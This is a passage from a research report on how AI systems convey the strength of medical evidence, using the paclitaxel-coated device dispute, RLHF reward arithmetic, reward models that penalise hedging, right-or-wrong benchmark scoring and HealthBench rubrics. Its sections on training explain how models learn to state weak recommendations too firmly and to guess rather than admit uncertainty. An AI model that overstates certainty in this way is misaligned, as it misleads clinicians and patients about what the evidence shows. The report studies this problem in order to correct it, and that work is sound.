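The table also draws on a meta-analysis of 39 trials, *Safety of paclitaxel-coated devices in the femoropopliteal arteries*, and an analysis of 259,137 French patients that Müller-Hülsbeck and colleagues cite. In the first two rows, the ratio is one percentage divided by the other.

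| Evidence | Deaths, coated | Deaths, uncoated | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 meta-analysis, five years | 14.7% | 8.1% | 1.8 |
| FDA's three trials, five years | 19.8% | 12.7% | 1.6 |
| Meta-analysis of 39 trials, one year | 4.3% | 4.5% | 1.06 (0.87–1.29) |
| SWEDEPAD 1, whole follow-up | – | – | 1.04 (0.92–1.17) |
| SWEDEPAD 2, five years | 4.57 per 100 a year | 3.28 per 100 a year | 1.47 (1.09–1.98) |
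| SWEDEPAD 2, whole follow-up | – | – | 1.18 (0.94–1.48) |
| French patients, median 4.1 years | 7.3 per 100 a year | 10.4 per 100 a year | 0.86 (0.84–0.89) |

The excess appears only in the five-year rows. SWEDEPAD 1 provides little evidence about five-year risk because its median follow-up was 2.67 years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Swedish Drug Elution Trial in Peripheral Arterial Disease* (2020), a trial summary since updated with the results. Its patients were also much sicker, and deaths from other causes could have hidden a small effect of the drug.

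Nordanstig and colleagues report higher mortality in SWEDEPAD 2 "over 5 years", but Fanelli and colleagues write that the excess occurred only "during the fifth year". The numbers fit the five-year period. A confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.98 implies roughly 170 deaths, while about 1,100 patients dying at around 4% a year would produce only about 45 deaths in any single year. The groups may not have differed significantly by the end of year four, as Müller-Hülsbeck and colleagues report, but the five-year result counts deaths from the start.

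Still, the ratio fell to 1.18 over the whole follow-up, with an interval that includes no difference. Fanelli and colleagues think this may point to chance. In *Paclitaxel in the lower limbs*, Katsanos and Spiliopoulos (2025) argue that later deaths dilute an early difference, as they often do in long trials. Either explanation could produce these figures.

The 14% reduction in deaths in the French study probably arose because doctors chose healthier patients for coated devices, a difference that the researchers' statistical adjustment may not have removed. Paclitaxel on a balloon is unlikely to reduce deaths that much, and a bias large enough to create that benefit could also hide a harm. Müller-Hülsbeck and colleagues also cite an analysis of 64,771 German patients that found no excess deaths over 11 years. Its long follow-up is a strength, but it is also observational.

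### Where the two sides part

The ESVS asks doctors to weigh "limited short-term procedural benefits" against "the lack of proven quality-of-life improvement" and "persisting uncertainty" about long-term mortality. It does not claim that the devices kill patients. Katsanos and Spiliopoulos go further and conclude that the harm outweighs the benefit, so some of the update's critics might find it too mild.

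Fanelli and colleagues reply that death was a secondary outcome in SWEDEPAD 2, that nobody has found a mechanism by which such small doses could kill years later, and that patient-level meta-analyses and registries have not established a causal link. They also defend the devices' benefit, arguing that earlier trials repeatedly found 40% to 60% fewer repeat procedures and that a quality-of-life questionnaire at one year might miss the value of an artery that stays open longer. SWEDEPAD 2 also pooled different balloons and stents, so poor results from one device could have masked good results from another.

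Some of their objections are weaker than others. They criticise the ESVS for changing its advice because of one trial, but according to Interventional News, the panel also considered long-term data from other coated-balloon trials and found "no or marginal clinical benefits". They also point out that a trial's lead author can be too attached to its findings to judge them fairly. Joakim Nordanstig did lead both SWEDEPAD 2 and the update, but Stefan Müller-Hülsbeck, who signed the objection, was first author on reports of two trials of a paclitaxel stent, so both sides have a stake in the question.

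Both sides accept that quality of life did not improve and that overall mortality did not differ significantly. They disagree about how much weight a guideline should give to a mortality signal that is statistically significant at one time point, is consistent with an earlier warning and has no known mechanism.

By a rough calculation that assumes constant death rates, the SWEDEPAD 2 figures would mean about 20 deaths per 100 patients over five years with coated devices and 15 without. Someone who gave this excess a one-in-ten chance of being real would still expect about one extra death per 200 patients. In the balloon trial described earlier, coating spared about 32 in every 200 patients a repeat procedure within three years. Weak recommendations are meant for choices like this, where informed patients could reasonably decide either way.

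The five-year result also deserves more weight than a typical chance finding in a secondary outcome, because Katsanos and colleagues had reported excess deaths at five years before SWEDEPAD 2 finished. It justifies telling patients about the risk, but it isn't strong enough to tell them that the devices shorten lives.

"Minority" here means only that Fanelli and colleagues disagree with the guideline. Müller-Hülsbeck and colleagues, writing for a subcommittee of Europe's interventional radiology society, CIRSE, say that "the majority of vascular specialists" agree with them but cite no survey. At the society's own 2026 congress, experts recommended selective use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Should drug-coated devices remain routine in leg artery treatment?*. An AI system that gave a headcount for either side would be inventing the number.

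### Studies that could change the advice

Two registered studies still have results to come:

- **SWEDEPAD 2 (NCT02051088).** The investigators have finished the main analysis and are working on others. Separate results for balloons and stents, or for individual products, would address the complaint about pooling, though each group would be small.
- **SIRONA (NCT04475783).** This trial compares paclitaxel-coated balloons with balloons coated in another drug, sirolimus, in 482 patients in Germany and Austria. PR Newswire's *SIRONA 3-Year Results* (2026), a company press release from November, reports that 7.4% of patients in each group had died (hazard ratio 1.16, 0.59 to 2.28). Follow-up continues to five years, so the final results should arrive in about 2028.

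SIRONA cannot settle the dispute because it has no uncoated group, so its results would look the same whether paclitaxel and sirolimus were equally harmful or equally harmless. It has also recorded only about 36 deaths so far, and a trial would need roughly 200 to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as SWEDEPAD 2's. It could still make the question less important if sirolimus balloons turned out to work as well as paclitaxel balloons or better.

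Müller-Hülsbeck and colleagues call for a new analysis that pools individual patients' data. Pooling SWEDEPAD 2 with the older trials could help more than either of the registered studies, especially if the analysis covered deaths beyond five years.

### Three answers to a clinician's question

Suppose a doctor asks whether to use a paclitaxel-coated balloon in a 70-year-old with claudication who is about to have a first procedure on a thigh artery. The three answers below are invented examples.

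- **Flat restatement:** "Use an uncoated balloon. European guidelines reserve paclitaxel-coated devices for selected patients whose artery has narrowed again after treatment."
- **False balance:** "Experts are divided on paclitaxel-coated balloons. Some believe they increase the risk of death, while others believe they are safe and effective. You and your patient should consider both views."
- **Recommendation with grade, dissent and trials:** "The ESVS's 2026 update would point to an uncoated balloon. It says coated devices 'may be considered' only for selected patients with restenosis, wording the society normally uses for a weak recommendation (class IIb). In SWEDEPAD 2, coated devices did not improve quality of life at one year. Deaths were higher over five years (hazard ratio 1.47, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.98) but not significantly so over the whole follow-up (1.18, 0.94 to 1.48). A group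 of European specialists, mostly interventional radiologists, thinks this is too little evidence to restrict the devices, because other studies found no excess and coating reduces repeat procedures. Further SWEDEPAD 2 analyses are under way. SIRONA should report five-year results in about 2028, but it has no uncoated group."

The flat restatement gives the ESVS's current advice correctly. But a doctor who read it would probably believe the question was settled, and might tell a patient who already had a coated stent that the stent had been a mistake. A model that had learned only from older texts might wrongly recommend a coated balloon just as flatly, since Raja and Secemsky (2023), in *Late Mortality and Paclitaxel-Coated Devices*, described these balloons as a first-line treatment.

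A doctor who read the falsely balanced answer would know that there was a dispute but not that a guideline panel had taken a position on it. The answer also misdescribes the dispute, because the ESVS says only that the long-term risk is uncertain. The phrase "Experts are divided" gives the doctor nothing to check and no way to judge which side has the better evidence.

The longest answer gives a doctor enough information to follow the recommendation or explain why they departed from it, and to tell the patient what is known about the risk. It takes much longer to read, and a doctor in a hurry might stop after the second sentence, so the recommendation and its grade need to come first. A working system should also copy the grade from the update itself rather than infer it from the wording, as the constructed answer does, because the inference could be wrong.

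All three answers need to name the condition. *Paclitaxel Coated Balloons for Haemodialysis Vascular Access Stenosis* (Brans, van Dusseldorp and Snoeijs, 2026), a review done with another ESVS guideline committee, found high-certainty evidence for a strong recommendation to use the balloons in a different group, dialysis patients whose access vessels have narrowed. A system that searched for the society's advice on "paclitaxel-coated balloons" could easily retrieve the advice for the wrong condition.

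### When to include a minority position

Almost every medical consensus has opponents, and an answer that mentioned them all would make settled questions look open. Raters in the BMJ Open audit were told to look for this false balance. Leaving out all dissent would avoid it, but would also hide disputes like the one over paclitaxel.

A system could instead include a minority position only if it passes four tests. The table shows the results for the objection to the ESVS update and the claim that vaccines cause autism.

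| Test | Objection to the ESVS update | Vaccines cause autism |
|---|---|---|
| Published where others can check it | Yes, in a journal | The best-known paper, on 12 children, appeared in the *Lancet* in 1998, and the journal retracted it in 2010 |
| Argued from data | Yes, from trials and registries | Not from data that have held up; large studies found no higher rate of autism in vaccinated children |
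| Held by qualified experts | Yes, by specialists who treat these arteries | Very few in the relevant fields |
| Relevant to the decision | Yes, it affects which device to use | It would be, if it were true |

The data test matters most because publication is a low bar, some doctors will support almost any claim, and a false claim about a serious harm is highly relevant to anyone who believes it. The test should therefore require dissenters to address the main evidence against their view. Fanelli and colleagues do this, even though they misdescribe the five-year result. People who still blame vaccines for autism have to explain away studies of very large numbers of children. An official who endorsed that claim without new data would not change the result of the test.

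A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism should still hear directly that they don't, and why. Excluding a claim as a minority position means not presenting it as a reasonable option, but an AI can still discuss it.

The data test would exclude people who are right before the data exist if it were applied too strictly. Before the 2009 trial of compression stockings after stroke, a sceptic could have pointed only to the lack of good evidence that they worked. Pointing to this lack of evidence should count as an argument from data when the guideline's grade shows that its own evidence is weak.

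A position that passes the tests still needs the right weight. The papers by Müller-Hülsbeck and colleagues and by Fanelli and colleagues each have 12 authors, 11 of whom are on both, so a system that counted papers would mistake one dissenting group for two. The Dutch guideline separately supports the view that the mortality concern had faded, but its passage on mortality relies on the FDA's 2023 statement and so does not address the results of SWEDEPAD 2.

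### Testing for open trials

The studies of colonoscopy advice, cancer drugs and unnecessary tests did not score whether answers mentioned an open trial.

A test of whether models flag relevant ongoing trials would need some questions with a registered trial that matches the patient, treatments and outcome, and some without one. A model would gain points for naming the right trial and saying what it could settle, and lose points for listing irrelevant ones. SIRONA would be a good test case, because a search for ongoing trials of paclitaxel balloons would find it, and a careless model would wrongly present it as the trial that will decide whether the balloons are safe. Testers would also have to date each question, since the correct answer changes when a trial's results come out.

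August 2025 would be a useful date for the claudication question. A correct answer then would have given the ESVS's 2024 recommendation for coated balloons (class IIa, level A) and added that a Swedish trial of more than 1,100 patients had finished enrolling but had not published its final results. Those results came out in September 2025, and by June 2026 the ESVS had restricted the devices.

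## Preference raters, reward models and confident wording

The colonoscopy study could not show why GPT-5 usually worded weak recommendations too firmly. One common explanation is training on human ratings. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to assert. The evidence supports a milder version. Tests that score answers only as right or wrong could also cause some of this behaviour.

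### How a mild preference can become a habit

A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then usually fine-tunes it on example answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as the dominant way to align language models with what users want. The developer fits a reward model to preference raters' choices, then trains the language model (now called the "policy") to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage.

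Reward models generally rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

Equal scores give 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. If a share *P* of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is

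*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The policy's training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight, β, times the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the policy's answers. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That is only possible if *r* − β ln(new probability / starting probability) has the same value for every answer. For two answers, this gives

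new odds of A = starting odds of A × exp([*r*(A) − *r*(B)] / β)

Suppose two answers give the same advice, one confidently and one tentatively, and 60% of raters prefer the confident one. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident version by about 58. A model that initially chose each version half the time would end up choosing the confident one 98% of the time. The other rows of the table vary one number at a time.

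| Raters preferring the confident version | β | Confident at the start | Confident at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 50% | 98% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 10% | 87% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 50% | 69% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the policy produces the two versions in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference, so the policy almost never produces the tentative version, even though 40% of raters liked it better.

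The 98% in this example is a limit rather than a forecast. It assumes that the two answers differ only in wording, that raters split 60 to 40 on every question, that the reward model learns this gap exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Real training rarely reaches the optimum, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and the reward also depends on many other features of an answer.

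It also assumes that raters like confident wording whether or not the evidence justifies it. If raters preferred firm wording for strong recommendations and tentative wording for weak ones, a model would learn to follow the guideline by the same arithmetic.

A similar amplification has happened with length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data learn to associate length strongly with reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also concludes that standard RLHF magnifies subtle quirks in the training data.

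### What raters prefer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,500 of these texts for quality, errors and assertiveness, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, but missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. A rater with no preference for confidence could therefore still reward a confident wrong answer because they missed the mistake.

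Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also strongly correlated (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply seem more assertive. Their cautious texts were a poor match for a guideline's "we suggest", because the hidden instruction told models to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Someone who dislikes an answer that sounds ignorant might not object to one that accurately reports a weak recommendation.

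Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, but they slightly preferred plain texts to ones with emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". Raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like displays of confidence, so their choices would push a model towards plain statements.

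A flat statement can inflate certainty without using any words that express it. "Inject dilute adrenaline", for example, turns a weak recommendation into an instruction. In a separate experiment in the same paper, people relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones.

Zhou and colleagues found a small preference for plain text over hedged text. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 9% is a ratio or a gap in percentage points, but either way plain text won only about 52% to 55% of comparisons. Under the assumptions of the example above, with β at 0.1, a model that started with an even split would end up giving the plain version 72% to 86% of the time. The true effect of hedging on raters could be even smaller, because these were existing texts that differed in other ways. Writers who hedge are probably wrong more often, and raters may have been reacting to the errors. One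 of the four datasets is also labelled synthetic, so its choices may not reflect human taste at all.

None of these raters needed medical knowledge. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest there is to a test with clinicians. It analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between pairs of answers to clinical questions, without knowing which model had written which answer. The clinicians also scored the answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the variation in their choices than accuracy and harmlessness did.

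Refusals and advice to escalate a case explained almost none of the variation, which is some evidence that clinicians don't penalize caution. But the researchers detected both with simple text rules, and neither is the same as marking a recommendation as weak.

Elhassan and colleagues also argue that the models clinicians prefer are often not the safest. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing scores for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from last in preference. But across the 12 models in the paper's table, preference and failure rate have almost no correlation (about −0.06). A figure in the paper shows −0.61, with no explanation for the difference. The models were also tested on different mixes of cases. The data suggest that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety, but they don't show that clinicians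 favour dangerous answers. The researchers did not vary hedging to test its effect.

### Reward models penalise hedging

Zhou and colleagues also gave the open reward model short answers to questions about capital cities. It scored plain answers 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would prefer the plain answer 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did in the training data. The comparison is rough because the trivia answers were unlike most of that data, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight dislike of hedging into a heavy penalty.

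Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence more directly. They added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to copies of the same answer. The models they tested as judges consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even for answers labelled the worse of their pair in the original dataset.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking, on questions with checkable answers. An ideal reward model would score a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer lowest. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at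 choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

This bias can be at least partly removed. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it. All five models then penalised hedging less, while their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%, which suggests that a reward model can identify good answers without penalising every hedge. The models also tended to score the direct version higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when they had not.

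Corrections can also go too far. Developers of several newer reward models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised long answers instead, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long right one. Rewarding hedging too much could similarly produce a chatbot that sounds unsure about everything, including strong recommendations.

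Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with any of the five reward models. They acknowledge that the training method and the starting model may also affect how much of a bias ends up in the finished system.

### Confidence before and after training

A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known evidence that later training damages calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints it. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often they were correct, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. The chart covers probabilities, not the wording of answers, and it can't separate the influence of raters from everything else that changed between the two versions.

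Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models and found that the base and fine-tuned versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF version used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions. The ratings were spread out before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterward.

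The results were less clear when Leng and colleagues trained models themselves. They report that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but in their table the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in nine of the 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B. On commonsense questions answered directly, it fell from 0.21 to 0.17 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its error, so confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%. The model was already badly overconfident before any preference training.

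In one of their remedies, Leng and colleagues raised the reward for high stated confidence when an answer scored better than recent ones and lowered it when an answer scored worse. This cut the error on the same questions to 0.05, with accuracy at 77%. The result is good experimental evidence that the design of the reward changes a model's stated confidence, even though ordinary RLHF had added little overconfidence here.

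Preference training can also damage calibration even when no rater prefers confident wording. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and one fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern when training Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data. In its DPO pairs, the preferred answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer was a random wrong option or a blank. Fine-tuning on the correct answers kept the model well calibrated, but DPO and reinforcement learning did not.

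The odds formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can't tell a batch of questions apart, option A is right for 70% of them and option B for 30%, and the model starts with exactly those probabilities. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, A earns 0.4 more on average. With β at 0.1, training raises the model's probability of choosing A above 99%, though A is still right only 70% of the time. Fine-tuning on example answers doesn't have this effect, because its score is best when the probabilities stay at 70% and 30%.

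The chat format may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. According to earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidence that chat-trained models state is better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though it still tends to be too high.

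### Right-or-wrong scoring

Kalai and colleagues offer an alternative explanation that does not depend on raters' preferences. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed scored answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know", but under its scoring guide, a fair answer containing made-up details could still score higher.

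They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model with confidence *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points at 90%. Because the instructions state the threshold, one model can do well at every setting by answering more questions when the penalty is low and fewer when it is high.

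Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises scores on these tests, but they do not measure how much developers' pursuit of high scores has changed their models, so the effect on any particular chatbot is uncertain. Right-or-wrong scoring affects behaviour more directly when developers use it as a training reward, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes rewarding correctness alone as a standard choice for training reasoning models.

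Right-or-wrong scoring could help explain why GPT-5 so often answered "yes" or "no" to Cochrane questions for which reviewers had found too little evidence, since such scoring rewards guesses. It explains the colonoscopy results less well. GPT-5's advice there was nearly always right, and a test that checked only the advice would award the same point for "inject adrenaline" as for "ESGE suggests injecting adrenaline". Such a test would neither encourage nor discourage the weaker wording, but raters who disliked hedges would discourage it.

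Human feedback can make models worse in this respect, but Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and related methods have reduced some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the threshold idea into a training reward. The model states a confidence *p* with each answer, and one version of the reward is 1 − (*p* − 1)² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time therefore scores higher on average if it states 70% confidence (0.49 points per answer) than if it always claims certainty (0.40).

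### Testing the claim on graded guidelines

Nearly all of this research concerns the model's confidence, not the certainty of the evidence. If a model has well-founded high confidence about what ESGE advises, a reward for calibrated confidence would encourage it to state even a weak recommendation without hedging. Training it to add that the recommendation is weak and rests on low-quality evidence requires a reward that checks its wording against the panel's published grade, or a rubric that scores whether it includes this information.

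No published study appears to have asked clinicians to choose between medical answers that differ only in hedging or in whether they report a grade. A study could take guideline recommendations of known strength and write each in two versions, one stated flatly and one with its grade. Both versions would need to give the same advice and be the same length, since adding a grade takes extra words and raters tend to favour longer answers. Clinicians and lay raters would then pick the better version, half with the guideline in front of them and half without. Detecting a 60% preference for the flat version would take about 200 independent comparisons, and detecting a 55% preference about 800.

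If raters chose the flat version equally often for strong and weak recommendations, their choices would show the bias that the RLHF explanation depends on. If raters who could see the guideline chose the graded version for weak recommendations, showing raters the guideline might be enough to correct the bias.

A second stage would test whether training passes the preference on to a model. Researchers could start with one model fine-tuned on example answers and train copies of it with different rewards.

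| Copy | What the reward reflects |
|---|---|
| Untouched | No further training |
| Rater-trained | The raters' choices as they made them |
| Balanced | The same choices, with pairs added so that flat and graded wordings win equally often |
| Right-or-wrong | Whether the advice is correct, and nothing else |

Judges who did not know which copy had written each answer would check whether its wording was too weak or too firm, using guidelines that none of the copies had trained on. If the rater-trained copy overstated weak recommendations more than the balanced copy did, raters' preferences would be responsible. If the right-or-wrong copy also did so, right-or-wrong scoring would be a separate cause. If the untouched copy was already as firm as the others, the firm wording would have come from earlier training, perhaps from medical texts that leave out the grades.

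A university laboratory could run the experiment, since Leng and colleagues trained their models on four graphics processors. The result might not hold for GPT-5, which is much larger and whose preference data OpenAI has not published.

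## HealthBench and physician-written rubrics

Raters who compare two finished answers seem to slightly prefer plain statements to hedged ones. Physicians who list beforehand what a good answer should contain can choose to reward hedging instead. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health answers, released in May 2025, uses physician-written rubrics that reward hedging, and developers now train models on similar rubrics. HealthBench is the best reason to doubt that human judgement always pushes models towards confident wording. But it seems to reward admitting that a patient's details are missing more clearly than reporting that a treatment's evidence is weak.

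### How HealthBench scores an answer

In HealthBench, a model answers the user's last message in each of 5,000 conversations, and each conversation has its own rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Language models generated most of the conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 rubric criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

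Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, checks whether the answer meets each one. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a test of their employer's clinical assistant. In one example, a doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, is bleeding into a joint and that their blood pressure is still falling after treatment with clotting factor. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor.

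| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the doctor to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If the answer had opened by telling the doctor to call for help, it would have scored 17 points, or 0.68, because the rubric both rewards that instruction and penalizes its omission. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, a single answer can keep a negative score, and only the average over all conversations must be between 0 and 1.

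### Two kinds of uncertainty

About a fifth of the conversations (1,071) are in the theme "responding under uncertainty". According to *Medmarks*, this theme tests appropriate hedging when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain. For some of the prompts, physicians also agreed on a label for the kind of uncertainty present. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used these labels for 711 prompts and calculated how often physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

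| Uncertainty in the prompt | Source | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible | Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |
| Irreducible only | Genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| None | – | 13.2% |

A model can reduce the first kind of uncertainty by asking the user a question. Questions can't resolve the second kind, so the model should explain what remains unknown. Needless hedging shows up in the third group, because a model that hedged every answer would do so there without a reason. A rubric can penalize this with negative points or by giving points only for a direct answer.

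In one conversation from the uncertainty theme, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. The rubric awards 5 points for appropriate hedging and 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested earned all 10 points by replying that it could not diagnose a headache from so little information, listing possible causes and suggesting that the user see a professional.

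A rater who disliked hedging might have marked that answer down, so the rubric does correct for that bias. But the answer's uncertainty is about what is wrong with the user. A model could learn to express that kind of uncertainty and still tell a doctor "you should inject adrenaline" before removing a polyp, in a case where it has all the relevant information about the patient and only the evidence is weak.

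*ClinAlign* (2026), which trains medical models on clinician-checked rubrics, uses "irreducible" uncertainty to mean uncertainty that only an examination or a test could resolve. This need not involve weak evidence, so a model that has learned to recommend a blood test may not have learned to report that trials of the treatment were small.

### Agreement between physicians and the grader

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. By a rough calculation, the physicians' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a little under 0.4, compared with 0.91 for the three specialists in the colonoscopy study.

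Physicians disagreed least on the criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most on those about seeking context (30.0%). They also didn't disagree more when the medical question was genuinely ambiguous, which suggests that they can judge how a response handles an unsettled question. Some of this could be due to the responses, though, since physicians agree more when a response is clearly good or clearly bad.

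GPT-4.1, the grading model, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Its macro F1 was 0.709. This measure gives equal weight to criteria met and not met, so a grader can't score well by always answering "met".

Agreement with physicians doesn't establish that a grader is right. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, looked at 5,105 cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The physicians disagreed with each other in 1,258 of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy could have been 66% or 100% on the same data, depending on which judgments were correct in those cases and in the ones where it contradicted both physicians.

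### Scores of current models

Developers and researchers usually publish overall HealthBench scores, and no scores on the uncertainty theme appear to be available for current models. In 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The new benchmark's scoring adjusts for length so that a model can't gain points just by writing more. The table gives results from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) for two leading models answering without extended reasoning.

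| Model | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 32.0 |

"Hard" is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original test. Claude Opus 5 leads on Professional before the adjustment, but GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead after it. On *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental-health conversations, the two models score within about a point of each other.

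The choice of grader can change scores by more than these differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 on HealthBench Hard in OpenAI's paper but 0.205 when Inspect Evals ran 250 of the conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, and none of these totals measures whether a model tells users that evidence is weak.

### Do the criteria reward naming the grade?

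No one appears to have published how many of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria reward naming an evidence grade, a minority position or an open trial. *GAPS* (2025), a competing test built on GRADE, criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its rubrics and the hierarchy of medical evidence. Even without that link, individual physicians could have written criteria that reward naming these things.

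The closest count comes from Kaul and Khurshid, who compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines and similar documents. They found 881 grounded in such a document, 28 that contradicted one, and 9 (less than 1% of the total) on points where the guideline acknowledged a gap in the evidence. This doesn't show how many criteria reward naming a grade, because those criteria could be among the 881.

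An invented rubric for the polyp example shows how much this matters. If its only criterion gives 7 points for recommending adrenaline, a clip or a loop, both the inflated and the faithful answers score 7 out of 7. A physician could add three more criteria:

- 5 points for stating that the recommendation is weak.
- 3 points for stating that the evidence is low quality.
- −6 points for presenting the treatment as something the doctor should or must do.

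The faithful answer would then score 15 out of 15 and the inflated one 1 out of 15.

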